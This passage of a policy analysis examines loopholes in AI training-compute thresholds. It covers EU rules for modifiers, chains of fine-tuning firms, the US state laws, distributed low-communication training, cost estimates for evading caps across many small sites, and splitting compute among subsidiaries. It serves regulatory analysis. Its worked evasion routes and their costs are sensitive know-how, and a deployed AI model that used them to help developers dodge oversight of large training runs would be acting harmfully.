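Different rules apply when another company changes the model. The Commission did not want every business that fine-tunes a model to take on a provider's duties, so it treats the company as a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative test for such a change is whether the modification used more than one third of the original model's training compute.

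The threshold is a fraction rather than a fixed number because training on the same amount of new data takes more compute in a larger model, so a fixed number would treat the same modification differently depending on the model's size. The European Commission's summary describes one-third as a high threshold that most fine-tuning will not reach. A modifier that does reach it generally has to document only its own changes and the new training data. If the original model already posed systemic risk, however, the modified version is presumed to pose it too, and the modifier must also evaluate the model, reduce risks and report incidents.

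Cursor's Composer 2.5 shows how the rule applies to a heavily modified model. Its base, Kimi K2.5, took roughly 5.9 × 10^24 FLOP, so the one-third threshold is about 2.0 × 10^24. Cursor appears to have added about 3.3 × 10^25, or 17 times the threshold. If Cursor placed the model on the EU market, it would be a provider, and because inherited parameters count, it would have to add the compute used for Kimi K2.5 to its own.

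For a model without systemic risk, the Commission defines training compute more narrowly, as the compute that directly contributes to parameter updates, and the one-third test uses this narrower figure. The guidelines don't specify whether generating attempts during reinforcement learning counts as a direct contribution. If it doesn't, a modifier that relies on reinforcement learning could have a large part of its compute left out.

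When a modifier doesn't know how much compute the original model took and can't estimate it, the Commission substitutes a fixed number. If the original model has systemic risk, the limit for the modification is one third of 10^25 FLOP, or 3.3 × 10^24. For any other general-purpose model, it is one third of 10^23, or 3.3 × 10^22.

### Four modifications of one model

A general-purpose model that took 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train could then be modified four times, using 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP each time. No single modification would reach the limit of one third of the original compute, or 2 × 10^24 FLOP.

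| Stage | Compute added (FLOP) | Running total (FLOP) | Share of original model | Share of model as received |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original training | 6.0 × 10^24 | 6.0 × 10^24 | – | – |
| First modification | 1.5 × 10^24 | 7.5 × 10^24 | 25% | 25% |
| Second modification | 1.5 × 10^24 | 9.0 × 10^24 | 25% | 20% |
| Third modification | 1.5 × 10^24 | 1.05 × 10^25 | 25% | 17% |
| Fourth modification | 1.5 × 10^24 | 1.2 × 10^25 | 25% | 14% |

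If the original provider carries out all four, the whole 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP counts toward one model. The total passes 10^25 during the third modification, and the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks. If it planned all the stages from the start, it should have included them in its first estimate and notified the Commission much earlier.

If four independent firms carry out one modification each, no firm exceeds one third, so none becomes a provider under the indicative test. The original developer's total stays at 6 × 10^24, because the firms were not working on its behalf. The finished model has the same training history as before, but no company has to notify anyone.

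The result is the same even if the fourth firm has complete records and knows that the total is 1.2 × 10^25. The guidelines' section on modifiers has no separate rule for a firm that knows the running total or for a series of modifiers. A firm is responsible for the compute it inherited only once it becomes a provider, and the one-third test counts only the compute used for its own modification. It is also unclear whether "the original model" means the first model in the chain or the one the firm received, but in this example all four firms stay below the limit on either reading.

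A single modifier can produce the same result, since a model that took between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP can pass the European threshold when less than a third is added to its compute. If eight firms in a chain each add just under a third to the compute of the model they receive, the total grows by a factor of about 4/3 each time and nearly tenfold overall.

The Commission has some room to close this gap without new legislation. The one-third figure is only indicative, and the test is whether the modification significantly changes the model. The Commission could argue that taking a model past 10^25 FLOP is such a change, whatever the percentage. It can also designate a model on the basis of its capabilities, though it would still have to decide which of the five companies is the provider. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative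 interpretation of the Act. This flexibility is a safeguard against an obvious abuse, but the fourth firm still can't know in advance what it has to do.

The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently reach the one-third threshold and calls the rule forward-looking. But the stages in this example are not especially expensive. At the chip prices and efficiencies used earlier to estimate the cost of Xiaomi's pre-training, 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP would cost roughly $2.4 million to $5.5 million.

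Other authors and legislators have chosen different cut-offs. Pistillo and Villalobos proposed that the United States count fine-tuning towards the threshold in Executive Order 14110, since revoked, if it exceeded 15 per cent of the original training compute. All four modifications in the example would count, as each uses 25 per cent of the original compute. But if a regulator measured each modification against the compute of the model as received, the fourth would fall just below 15 per cent. The proposal also covers only what counts towards the total, so someone would still have to decide which firm is responsible for that total.

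Under California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, a company that fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have created a new covered model. Smaller changes would have produced only a "derivative" of the old one. A fixed threshold like this is easy to apply when the original model's compute is unknown, but a chain of modifications can escape it if each one stays below the threshold.

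### Later training in California, New York and Illinois

Under California's SB 53, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, a frontier model's compute includes the compute used for the original training run and for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or "other material modifications the developer applies" to an earlier foundation model. The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the Illinois bill, as published by the Illinois General Assembly, contain the same wording.

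The sentence works for a single developer. With the example's figures multiplied by ten to suit the American threshold of 10^26 operations, the developer trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations and modifies it four times, using 1.5 × 10^25 each time. The total is 1.2 × 10^26, so the model is a frontier model.

With four separate firms, the outcome depends on how a court reads the definitions. The sentence includes the original run and the modifications that "the developer" applies, but it doesn't mention modifications by other companies in between. The fourth firm might therefore count 6 × 10^25 for the original run and 1.5 × 10^25 for its own work, for a total of 7.5 × 10^25. If the court treated everything done before the firm received the model as part of the original training, the total would be 1.2 × 10^26.

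Even then, the firm might not be a frontier developer. California and New York define one as a person who has trained a frontier model and "has used, or intends to use" at least the required computing power to train it. Read literally, this requires the firm itself to have used more than 10^26 operations, and each firm in the example used only 1.5 × 10^25. The model would be a frontier model without a frontier developer, unless it could be argued that the firms acted in concert and so count as one person.

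The Illinois definition covers anyone who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications" in the definition of a frontier model, and it omits the words about what the person has used. This leaves more room to include inherited compute, though a court could decide that the three states meant the same thing. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls their threshold definitions "materially identical".

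Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), filed on 19 May, the original developer of a frontier model would not have counted as the frontier developer of a version modified by an unaffiliated person. The modifier would have, if they met the definition with respect to that version. The text that the Senate passed two days later does not contain this wording. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* lists four Senate amendments and none from the House, which suggests that the final law doesn't contain it either. The wording would have made it clear that the original developer wasn't responsible for the modified version, but not how much inherited compute a modifier has to count.

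New York briefly had a rule on distillation. According to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026), the RAISE Act as signed in December 2025 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and also models distilled from them if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute. A distilled model could therefore be covered even if its own training took far less than 10^26 operations, and nobody had to work out what share of the original model's compute to attribute to it.

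It never took effect. The governor had negotiated changes with the legislature, and she signed them on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment replaced the original article with one modelled on California's, and the new definitions do not mention distillation. A student model now counts as a frontier model in New York only if its own compute exceeds 10^26 operations.

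| What goes into the total | EU guidelines | California, New York and Illinois |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Later training by the same developer | Counts | Counts |
| Original training of a model that another company made | Counts if the modifier is a provider | Counts towards the model, but perhaps not towards the modifier's own use |
| Modifications by companies in between | Count if the modifier is a provider | No express rule |
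| Generating private synthetic data | Counts, including discarded data | No express rule |
| Training the teacher in distillation | Does not count | No express rule |
| When an outside modifier becomes responsible | Indicatively, above one third of the original compute | No separate test |

### Missing records, open models and shared ancestors

A cumulative rule depends on records that another company may hold or that may not exist. The European fallback sets a lower limit for modifiers that lack this information. In the example above, a firm that knows the original model took 6 × 10^24 FLOP can add at most 2 × 10^24 without becoming a provider. A firm that neither knows this figure nor can estimate it can add only 3.3 × 10^22, one sixtieth as much. The example's modification of 1.5 × 10^24 is 45 times this lower limit, so the second firm becomes a provider.

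This gives firms a good reason to find out where their model came from. Oddly, though, four firms without that information would all have to document their changes, while the four well-informed firms have no duties. A firm caught by the fallback also becomes a provider but still can't work out whether the model has passed 10^25 FLOP, because it doesn't know the starting figure.

Under the American definitions, a company that fine-tunes a model of unknown origin has to estimate the compute used in the original training run as best it can, and the statutes don't give it a margin of error or a substitute number.

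Records of a model's earlier training are more likely to be missing when its weights are open, meaning that anyone can download its parameters. An outsider can often estimate the compute used in the original training run from the size of the downloaded model and the number of training tokens, which many developers publish, at least for pre-training. But a download doesn't come with a reliable record of every earlier fine-tuning stage, and the Composer 2 announcement shows that a company may not even mention the base model.

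The Commission requires a provider that starts from downloaded parameters to count the compute that produced them, but it doesn't require a provider that trains on downloaded synthetic text to count the compute that generated the text. This is somewhat reasonable, since a model's parameters usually have a traceable source and text from the internet often does not. Even so, two developers could benefit from the same large model, one through its parameters and the other through its published outputs, and end up with very different compute totals.

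Adding up all the compute can also count the same work twice. Suppose two teams take a base model trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, each fine-tunes its own copy with another 1.5 × 10^24, and a provider then merges the results. Each version has a total of 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP, so adding the two gives 1.5 × 10^25, which is over the threshold. But the chips performed only (6 + 1.5 + 1.5) × 10^24 = 9 × 10^24 FLOP, because both versions share the same base. The Commission tells providers to include the compute used to train the merged parameters, but doesn't say how to count a shared base model. The sensible reading is to count each operation once, which requires a record of all the models that the merged model was built from.

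A rule that limits compute per model can safely count a base model's training compute toward every model built on it. If ten companies build on the same base, each of the ten models has benefited from all of the base's training. Under a limit on the total compute of a company or country, the base should be counted only once.

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes seven principles for accounting standards. The principles are meant to leave developers little room to game the figures, avoid discouraging them from reducing risks, and make the results consistent across companies and jurisdictions.

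The current rules meet these aims only in part. The exclusion of teachers and the treatment of successive modifiers leave room for gaming. The Commission does better on risk reduction, because it doesn't count evaluations or red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. But training that makes a model safer also changes its parameters, so it counts in Europe and, as fine-tuning, in the three American states. A developer close to a threshold could stay below it by doing less safety training, though such training usually takes so little compute that this will seldom matter. The rules do worst on consistency, since the same student model could have one total under the European guidelines and another under state laws that don't mention synthetic data.

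### Triggers for testing a model again

Developers' own safety frameworks can also add up successive changes, even without a complete history. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required a new comprehensive assessment when a model was notably more capable than the last one assessed. One trigger was a fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that also reflects better training methods. The other was six months' worth of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements.

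Both triggers are measured from the last full assessment, so a developer gains nothing by dividing its work into smaller stages. In the example, the four modifications together only double the model's raw compute, so they would not set off the fourfold trigger unless better methods made up the difference. They would set off the other trigger once they amounted to six months of fine-tuning. Missing records also matter less, because a company that adopts an open model can test it on arrival and measure later changes from that point. But such a policy binds only the company that wrote it, and that company can change it.

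New York and Illinois now require each large developer to have a framework that describes how it decides when it has modified a frontier model substantially enough to require new disclosures. Neither state sets a figure for compute or time, so developers choose their own threshold. Every three months, unless they arrange a different schedule, large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models.

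A developer could therefore judge each modification against the version just before it and find that none was substantial, even if the model had changed a great deal since its last published assessment. Anthropic's 2024 rule avoided this by measuring changes from the last model that was fully assessed. The New York and Illinois statutes would let a developer use either method, as long as it describes the one it chooses.

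## Spreading one training run over many sites

Adding up the compute used in a model's training stages helps only if the regulator knows the training took place. Large runs are currently hard to miss. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) estimates that the largest draw well over 100 megawatts, enough for about 80,000 households. Rahman points out that outsiders can track data centres of that size with satellite images and electricity grid data. If a developer could spread the same run over many small sites, none of them would stand out. Until recently this was impractical, because the chips in a training run have to exchange enormous amounts of data.

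### Why training normally happens in one cluster

Developers train a large model on thousands of chips at once, usually with a method called data parallelism. They put a copy of the model on each group of chips and give every copy a different share of the data. Each copy calculates a gradient, a list of numbers that shows how its parameters should change. The groups then average their gradients and make the same change to every copy before the next step begins. This keeps the copies identical, so the training proceeds as if a single computer were processing all the data.

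The chips make this exchange at every step, which means several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. A gradient contains one number for each parameter, so a model with hundreds of billions of parameters generates a great deal of traffic. Connections inside a modern data centre carry 400 gigabits per second or more, according to Rahman, whereas a typical home connection uploads at about 60 megabits per second. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model like DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, over home connections in the ordinary way would take around 5,000 years. Each exchange would take about 8 days, and the training involves about 235,000 of them.

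Adding chips to a run increases the data traffic between them, even inside a data centre. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates that moving data would make runs above about 2 × 10^28 FLOP inefficient if they had to finish within three months. All copies of the model must also finish each step before any can start the next, so one slow or broken chip holds up the rest. Rahman notes that Meta recorded 419 hardware failures in 54 days while training Llama 3.1-405B on 16,384 chips.

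### Training copies separately and synchronising them rarely

The simplest way to reduce the traffic is to synchronise the copies less often. In local SGD, which Rahman traces to a 2019 paper by Stich, each copy trains alone for a set number of steps before the sites average their parameters. (SGD stands for stochastic gradient descent, the standard procedure of making many small adjustments.) If the copies synchronise every 100 steps, they exchange data a hundredth as often as they would if they synchronised after every step.

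Google DeepMind's DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication" training, improved on this in 2023. The copies again train separately, but they don't simply adopt the average. For each copy, the system subtracts the new parameters from the ones that all the copies last shared. It then averages these differences and treats the result as if it were a gradient:

average change = mean over all copies of (last shared parameters − copy's own parameters)

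new shared parameters = outer step (last shared parameters, average change)

The outer step carries over some of the movement from earlier rounds. Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues (2026) report in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* that this produces much better models than plain averaging. According to Epoch AI, the copies can train alone for up to 500 steps with only a small loss of performance.

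DiLoCo reduces the total traffic, but the sites still send all of it in one burst at the end of each round. Streaming DiLoCo (2025) divides the parameters into fragments and synchronises them one after another while training continues. Developers can also make each message smaller by rounding the numbers coarsely or sending only the largest changes. Each site keeps what it left out and adds it to a later message, so most of the information arrives eventually.

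The copies in these methods still have to wait for each other at every synchronisation. Decoupled DiLoCo, which Google published in April 2026, removes most of the waiting. Each group of chips trains at its own speed and sends fragments to a central program. That program waits for a minimum number of groups and a short grace period, then combines whatever has arrived, giving more weight to groups that have processed more data. If a site fails, the others carry on, and the failed one can catch up later.

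Douillard, Rush and colleagues simulated 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year. With the chips split into eight separate groups, the system spent 88 per cent of its time on useful training, compared with 58 per cent for ordinary training that could continue on fewer chips after failures. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) gives a simulated bandwidth requirement of 0.84 gigabits per second across eight data centres, compared with 198 for the ordinary method. In a real test, Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronisation.

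The main drawback of all these methods is that copies trained apart learn somewhat different things, and averaging them loses part of what each has learned. Epoch AI cites experiments in which going from one site to eight worsened the model as much as dividing the training compute by 1.5. If every further eightfold increase in sites had the same effect, 10,000 sites would need about six times as much compute as a single cluster to train an equally good model.

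Google's results look better. With eight groups, its models averaged 64.1 per cent on benchmarks, against 64.4 per cent with ordinary training. But a benchmark average can hide a modest loss, and Google compared the method with ordinary training only on models of up to 9 billion parameters. The two findings may also be compatible, since the loss seems to shrink as models get larger.

### Distributed and decentralised training

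Kryś and colleagues recommend distinguishing "distributed" from "decentralised" training, terms that writers often use interchangeably. They call a run distributed when one organisation coordinates it across several distant sites, and decentralised when many parties contribute hardware and no central organisation coordinates it. They add that no project was fully decentralised when they wrote in 2025, because some company or server still organised part of the work.

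Large companies already spread training runs over more than one data centre, usually because of limits on electricity supply. Kryś and colleagues name OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Google's Gemini 1.5 as examples, though neither company has published the distances between its sites. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* sketches a 10-gigawatt run spread over a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, but expects developers to build bigger single sites first. A regulator could easily find these dozen sites, because they would be among the largest data centres in the world and linked by fast cables.

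Companies that run decentralised training projects, such as Prime Intellect, Nous Research and Pluralis, want volunteers and small firms to pool their chips so that people outside the largest companies can train competitive open models.

A developer evading a limit would most likely use distributed training over many small sites. It would own or rent all the hardware, so a regulator that uncovered the scheme would know whom to hold responsible. In a fully decentralised run, there might be nobody to hold responsible. Kryś and colleagues also warn that authorities might be unable to stop such a run, because if some participants dropped out, the rest could reorganise and continue.

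### The largest runs so far

Rahman describes Covenant-72B as the largest published run based on DiLoCo. The company Covenant AI released the 72-billion-parameter model in March 2026, and training it took 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. That is about half of the 10^24 cap in the treaty that Scher and colleagues proposed, and about a twentieth of the European threshold.

| Run | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Who could contribute |
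| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | Approved participants |
| Consilience (Nous Research) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | About 2.9 × 10^23, by the usual formula | Approved participants |
| Covenant-72B (Covenant AI) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | Anyone with suitable hardware |
| Pluralis-8B (Pluralis) | 8 billion | 500 billion | 3.08 × 10^22 | Anyone, after an initial phase |

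The newest of these, *Agora* (2026), describes a 40-day run that ended on 23 June 2026 and used about a fifteenth as much compute as Covenant-72B.

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes how strangers trained one model together over ordinary internet connections. At least 70 participants contributed at some point, with an average of about 17 in each round. They trained separately for 20 minutes, then spent about 70 seconds exchanging updates compressed more than 146-fold. Their chips were therefore computing about 94.5 per cent of the time, compared with about 82 per cent for INTELLECT-1, a much smaller model.

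Anybody could join, so the organisers needed protection against useless or dishonest work. A program applied a sample of the updates to the model and checked whether the model's errors fell. It rejected poor contributions, and a blockchain system paid participants for good ones.

The finished model scored 67.1 per cent on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, against 65.6 per cent for Meta's Llama-2-70B. On HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick a sensible continuation of a short text, it scored 80.6 per cent against 84.3. Llama-2-70B had trained on almost twice as many tokens. These scores can't isolate the effect of low-communication training, because Llama 2 dates from 2023 and the two models learned from different data. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't controlled. Their result shows that the method works for a 72-billion-parameter model, but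 not how much better the model would have been if trained in one cluster.

In December 2025, before Covenant-72B came out, Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralised runs used about 1,000 times less compute than the largest centralised ones. Decentralised runs had been growing about 20-fold a year since 2020 and frontier runs about fivefold. If both trends continued, decentralised runs would catch up in about five and a half years.

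Epoch AI doubts that the faster trend will last that long. It thinks the technical problems are solvable but expects a shortage of contributed chips to be the obstacle. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, is the largest collaborative computing effort so far. At its peak speed it could have performed about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, though its hardware would have been less effective for AI training. Bitcoin mining equipment is worth about $30 billion, enough to buy AI computing for a run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP. Judging by these two examples, Epoch AI expects rapid growth to continue for three to six years, and thinks decentralised projects are unlikely to reach the frontier this decade.

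These forecasts are about volunteers and small companies. A rich developer or a government that wanted to train a forbidden model could simply buy the chips.

### Rahman's estimate of what distribution costs

Rahman built a simulator to estimate what such a buyer would have to spend. His scenarios assume very strict rules, under which no site may hold more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, and slow connections of 100 megabits per second between sites. The buyer has about two years to finish the training run.

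The simulator starts from the number of operations the chips perform for training and reduces it twice:

equivalent centralised compute = operations performed × distribution efficiency × proportion penalty

The result is the amount of compute one cluster would have needed to train an equally good model with the ideal balance between model size and data.

Distribution efficiency has several components. Infrequent synchronisation wastes about 2 to 10 per cent of the compute, and compressing the updates wastes about 1 per cent. The largest loss usually comes from averaging many copies of the model that have drifted apart. Rahman compares two copies to walkers descending parallel valleys, whose average position may be on top of the hill between them. In his cases this component of efficiency ranges from 0.15 to 0.90, and it is lowest with many copies of a small model. If the developer splits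 each copy between several sites, the extra traffic causes a further loss.

The proportion penalty arises because a small site has limited memory and can hold only a model of limited size. A developer with many such sites has far more compute than a model of that size needs, and uses the excess to train it on more data. This helps less than making the model bigger would.

| Case | Hardware cost | Distribution efficiency | Compute left after distribution | Proportion penalty | Equivalent centralised compute |
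| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^24 FLOP | $1.6 million | 80% | 1.3 × 10^24 | 0.98 | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 10^25 FLOP | $31 million | 37% | 1.0 × 10^25 | 0.63 | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | $441 million | 15% | 3.8 × 10^25 | 0.32 | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| 10^26 FLOP | $3.8 billion | 39% | 1.0 × 10^26 | 0.21 | 2.1 × 10^25 |

In the second case, the chips perform about 2.8 × 10^25 operations. Distributing the work reduces their value to about 10^25, and the poor proportions reduce it further, to 6.4 × 10^24. Efficiency recovers in the last case because the simulator switches to splitting each copy between sites, which wastes fewer operations but takes far more hardware.

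Rahman estimates that reaching 10^25 FLOP this way costs about three times as much as in a single cluster, before the proportion penalty is included. Counting both losses, the developer performs more than four times as many operations as a well-proportioned centralised run would need for an equally good model. The hardware cost for 10^25 FLOP also depends heavily on connection speed, falling to about $13 million at 1 gigabit per second and rising to $2.8 billion at 10 megabits per second.

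### What the headline costs leave out

Rahman concludes that developers could evade the treaty's cap for $1.6 million, the EU threshold for $31 million and California's threshold for $3.8 billion. This money would pay for hardware that does the training, but the resulting models would be weaker than one would expect from the targets.

The $3.8 billion in the 10^26 case buys a model equivalent to one trained in a single cluster with about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which matches Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. A developer could train that model in one cluster and stay well below California's threshold, so it would gain nothing by evading the rule. The same is true of the $31 million case in Europe, because the equivalent centralised run uses 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP and the EU's threshold is 10^25. The developer would have to spend something closer to the $441 million case to get a model that would have crossed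 the EU threshold if trained in one cluster. The proposed treaty is the only one of the three regimes where the cheapest case produces a model that the developer could not lawfully have trained in one cluster.

Wasted operations still count towards the EU's cumulative total, so the second case would come to about 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP if the Commission found out about it.

Rahman thinks his quality figures are too harsh when a model has only moderately more data than the ideal. Developers often choose such proportions anyway, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. This argument is fair for the 10^25 case, where the model trains on seven times the ideal amount of data, but much less convincing for the 10^26 case, where it trains on 51 times the ideal amount.

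At that ratio, the developer would also have to repeat its data many times, which would lower the model's quality further. Rahman assumes an unlimited supply of good text and says the largest runs would need tens of trillions of different tokens, but his own figures imply much more. The model in the 10^26 case has 180 billion parameters and takes about 2.5 × 10^26 operations to train, which by the usual formula means about 235 trillion tokens. Llama 3.1-405B was trained on 15.6 trillion.

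The costs cover hardware but not buildings or staff, and they assume that the chips run for up to 740 days. Rahman takes this period from a formula for the longest sensible training run:

longest run = 1 ÷ (growth of hardware + growth of software + growth of investment)

The faster chips improve and spending grows, the sooner a later training run will overtake one already under way. At current growth rates, this limits the useful length of a run to about four and a half months. The limit reaches two years only if a treaty slows progress drastically, as Rahman assumes. A developer that had to finish in six months instead of two years would need roughly four times as many chips to perform the same number of operations, and training would be less efficient because it would use more copies of the model.

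The simulator also extrapolates far beyond any experiment. Rahman fitted its main efficiency factors to experiments with models of up to 16 billion parameters and up to 16 copies, but his scenarios involve models 10 to 300 times larger and up to 250 times as many copies. The training run for Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters, went better than he had assumed, so he raised the simulator's standard compression from 16-fold to 150-fold. But that run used about a hundredth as much compute as the largest runs he considers feasible, and it had only about 17 contributors at a time.

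The error could go in either direction. Rahman says his extrapolations are generally pessimistic, and his losses grow faster than Epoch AI's. In his simulator, a run at the scale of Llama 3.1-405B needs more than six times the compute when spread over hundreds of sites, whereas Epoch AI's rough rule gives a loss that large only at 10,000 sites. But using his cautious estimate for the loss from splitting a model between sites would roughly halve the quality-adjusted compute of a run with 2,000 sites. The $1.6 million case is fairly close to existing experiments, while the $3.8 billion case is so far beyond them that it is little more than a guess.

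### Limits on clusters

A limit on a model's training compute defines what a regulator should count, but it doesn't help the regulator find the chips. Cluster limits are meant to do that by requiring owners to register or report any group of chips above a certain size, whatever the chips are used for.

Executive Order 14110, since revoked, contained such a rule for clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second with fast internal connections. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the connection speed as 100 gigabits per second. Rahman gives 300, in a description that covers both the order and the rule proposed to implement it. Both speeds are far above what low-communication training needs, so a developer linking its sites over ordinary internet connections would have had several small clusters under this definition, none large enough to report.

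The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues sets its registration limit at 16 H100s, over 6,000 times lower than the American figure. That many chips cost several hundred thousand dollars, so the rule would reach many ordinary businesses and laboratories.

Rahman's results suggest that even this limit is too high to protect the treaty's 10^24 cap, since a developer could exceed the cap with $1.6 million of hardware and no registered cluster. The limit is more useful at 10^25 and above because it forces the developer to use many small sites, which causes most of the losses in Rahman's table. No law currently imposes such a limit, so a developer trying to avoid today's thresholds could use fewer, larger sites and lose much less.

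Another weakness of the treaty's limit is that it measures only how fast a cluster computes. A site using chips with a lot of memory for their speed can hold a much larger model while staying under the limit, which reduces both the drift between copies and the proportion penalty. Rahman therefore proposes adding a memory test. Owners would have to register a cluster if it exceeded either the computing capacity of 16 H100s or 1,280 gigabytes of the fast memory built into AI chips, which is the amount 16 H100s contain.

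He estimates that this would reduce the largest model an unregistered site could hold from about 240 billion parameters to 91 billion. The developer would need about five times as many sites to train an equally good model, and an illicit 10^25 FLOP model would cost roughly 50 per cent more. Standard servers and research workstations would remain exempt.

A 50 per cent increase would raise the cost at 10^25 FLOP from about $31 million to $46 million, which is unlikely to stop a developer willing to pay the first amount. The greater number of sites probably matters more, since each one needs equipment and staff and gives investigators another chance to find the operation. The memory test would not affect the cheapest case, because the sites that Rahman uses to reach 10^24 FLOP already fit within 1,280 gigabytes. Breaking the treaty's own cap would therefore still cost $1.6 million.

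A memory limit also works less well if sites don't each need to hold a whole model. Pluralis already divides its models between participants so that people with small machines can join. Toth and Oprisa (2026), in *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain*, go further and train each part of a model separately, with its own learning objective. Their small test model came close in quality to one trained normally, but quality dropped sharply when too few updates arrived on time. The paper comes from a company promoting the method, and nobody has tried it on a model near frontier size. Dividing a model between distant sites is still expensive, and the memory limit relies on that.

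### Whether compute thresholds can survive

AI policy writer Dean Ball argues in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* that training across many sites could make compute thresholds ineffective. He uses "decentralized" for any run that spans several data centres. He wrote the piece shortly after the veto of SB 1047 in 2024, before most of the runs described here.

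Ball already considered thresholds a poor basis for lasting regulation, because compute gets cheaper and small models catch up with older large ones. Spreading a run over many facilities also prevents the state from seeing how big it is. His example is a rule requiring data centres to check the identity of customers who use enough compute to train a regulated model. Anyone who wants to avoid the check then knows how much compute they can use at each facility. Ball also expects distributed training to improve, because almost everyone in AI would benefit from it. Large companies are short of electricity in any one place, universities and startups want to pool their chips, and Chinese developers have to manage with fewer advanced chips because of American export controls.

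He was much less certain that large-scale evasion would work. He didn't know whether a run could span data centres with different owners, how many facilities it could use, or whether it could combine different kinds of chips. Developers have since answered some of this. Independent participants trained Covenant-72B together, and Google mixed two generations of its own chips in one run without an obvious loss of quality. It is still unclear how many facilities a run could use, since even the largest published runs have involved only a few dozen sites at a time.

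Kryś and colleagues reply that low-communication training changes how developers can use compute but doesn't reduce how much they need. The companies with the most chips will still train the best models, and they can adopt any useful technique that smaller projects invent. Advanced chips also remain expensive, partly because of their fast memory. Kryś and colleagues therefore expect export controls and other limits on access to chips to remain useful. Rahman estimates that a distributed run needs more chips than a centralised one, which supports their view.

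This reply is stronger for high compute limits than for low ones. At 10^26 FLOP, an evader would need billions of dollars' worth of scarce hardware, and suppliers and governments would probably notice the purchases. But $31 million of hardware is a tiny fraction of the world's supply, which Epoch AI puts at the equivalent of 15.7 million H100s. Scarcity won't prevent a purchase that small or make the training run visible, and visibility was Ball's main concern.

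Regulators depend on developers' honesty even when training takes place in one building. Ansari finds that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all rely on compute figures that developers report themselves, and have no independent technical means of checking them. A huge data centre at least gives a regulator a reason to ask what its owner is training.

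## Dividing compute among companies and accounts

Identifying the owner of a data centre is of limited use if one owner can appear under several names. Suppose a law allowed each company 10^25 FLOP of training a year. An owner that wanted 3.6 × 10^25 could set up four subsidiaries and have each use 9 × 10^24. The chips could stay in one building and work on one model, so the owner would avoid the technical losses of spreading a run over distant sites. The owner would have to pay some registration fees and do some extra bookkeeping.

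A compute limit would not cover work split among several companies unless the law also defined when separate companies count as one. Lawmakers have decided this based on who owns a company, who controls it, and who it does the work for.

### Ownership and the 50 per cent rule

American chip export controls are the best record of how such rules work in AI. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China. It also keeps an Entity List of companies, and anyone supplying them with controlled American goods needs a licence. For years a listing applied only to the named company and to branches that were not separate legal entities, according to Foley Hoag's *Understanding BIS's Affiliates Rule And Compliance Implications* (2025).

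A listed company could therefore keep buying through a subsidiary. BIS listed the Chinese server maker Inspur in 2023 but did not add six of its subsidiaries until March 2025. Tom's Hardware's *US expands China trade blacklist, closes subsidiary loopholes* reports that Inspur had by then used some of them to evade the restrictions.

In September 2025 BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, which extends the restrictions to any foreign company that listed companies own by 50 per cent or more. National Law Review's *BIS’s 50% Rule* (2026) explains how ownership is counted. The stakes of different listed owners are added together, so holdings of 30 and 20 per cent are enough. The rule also applies down a chain of ownership. If a listed company owns half of firm B, and B owns half of firm C, the rule covers both firms, even though the listed company's indirect share of C is only 25 per cent. If the listed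 company owns 49 per cent of B and no other listed company has a stake, the rule covers neither firm.

The Entity List and a similar list of military users together name over 3,000 entities. Mondaq's *New US Commerce Department Global License Requirements For Transactions Involving Affiliates* (2025) estimates that the rule raises the number of restricted companies well into the tens of thousands. BIS does not publish the names of the added companies, so each seller has to find out who owns its customer. If a seller knows that a customer has a listed owner but can't establish the size of the stake, it has to resolve the question, obtain a licence or find an exception that applies.

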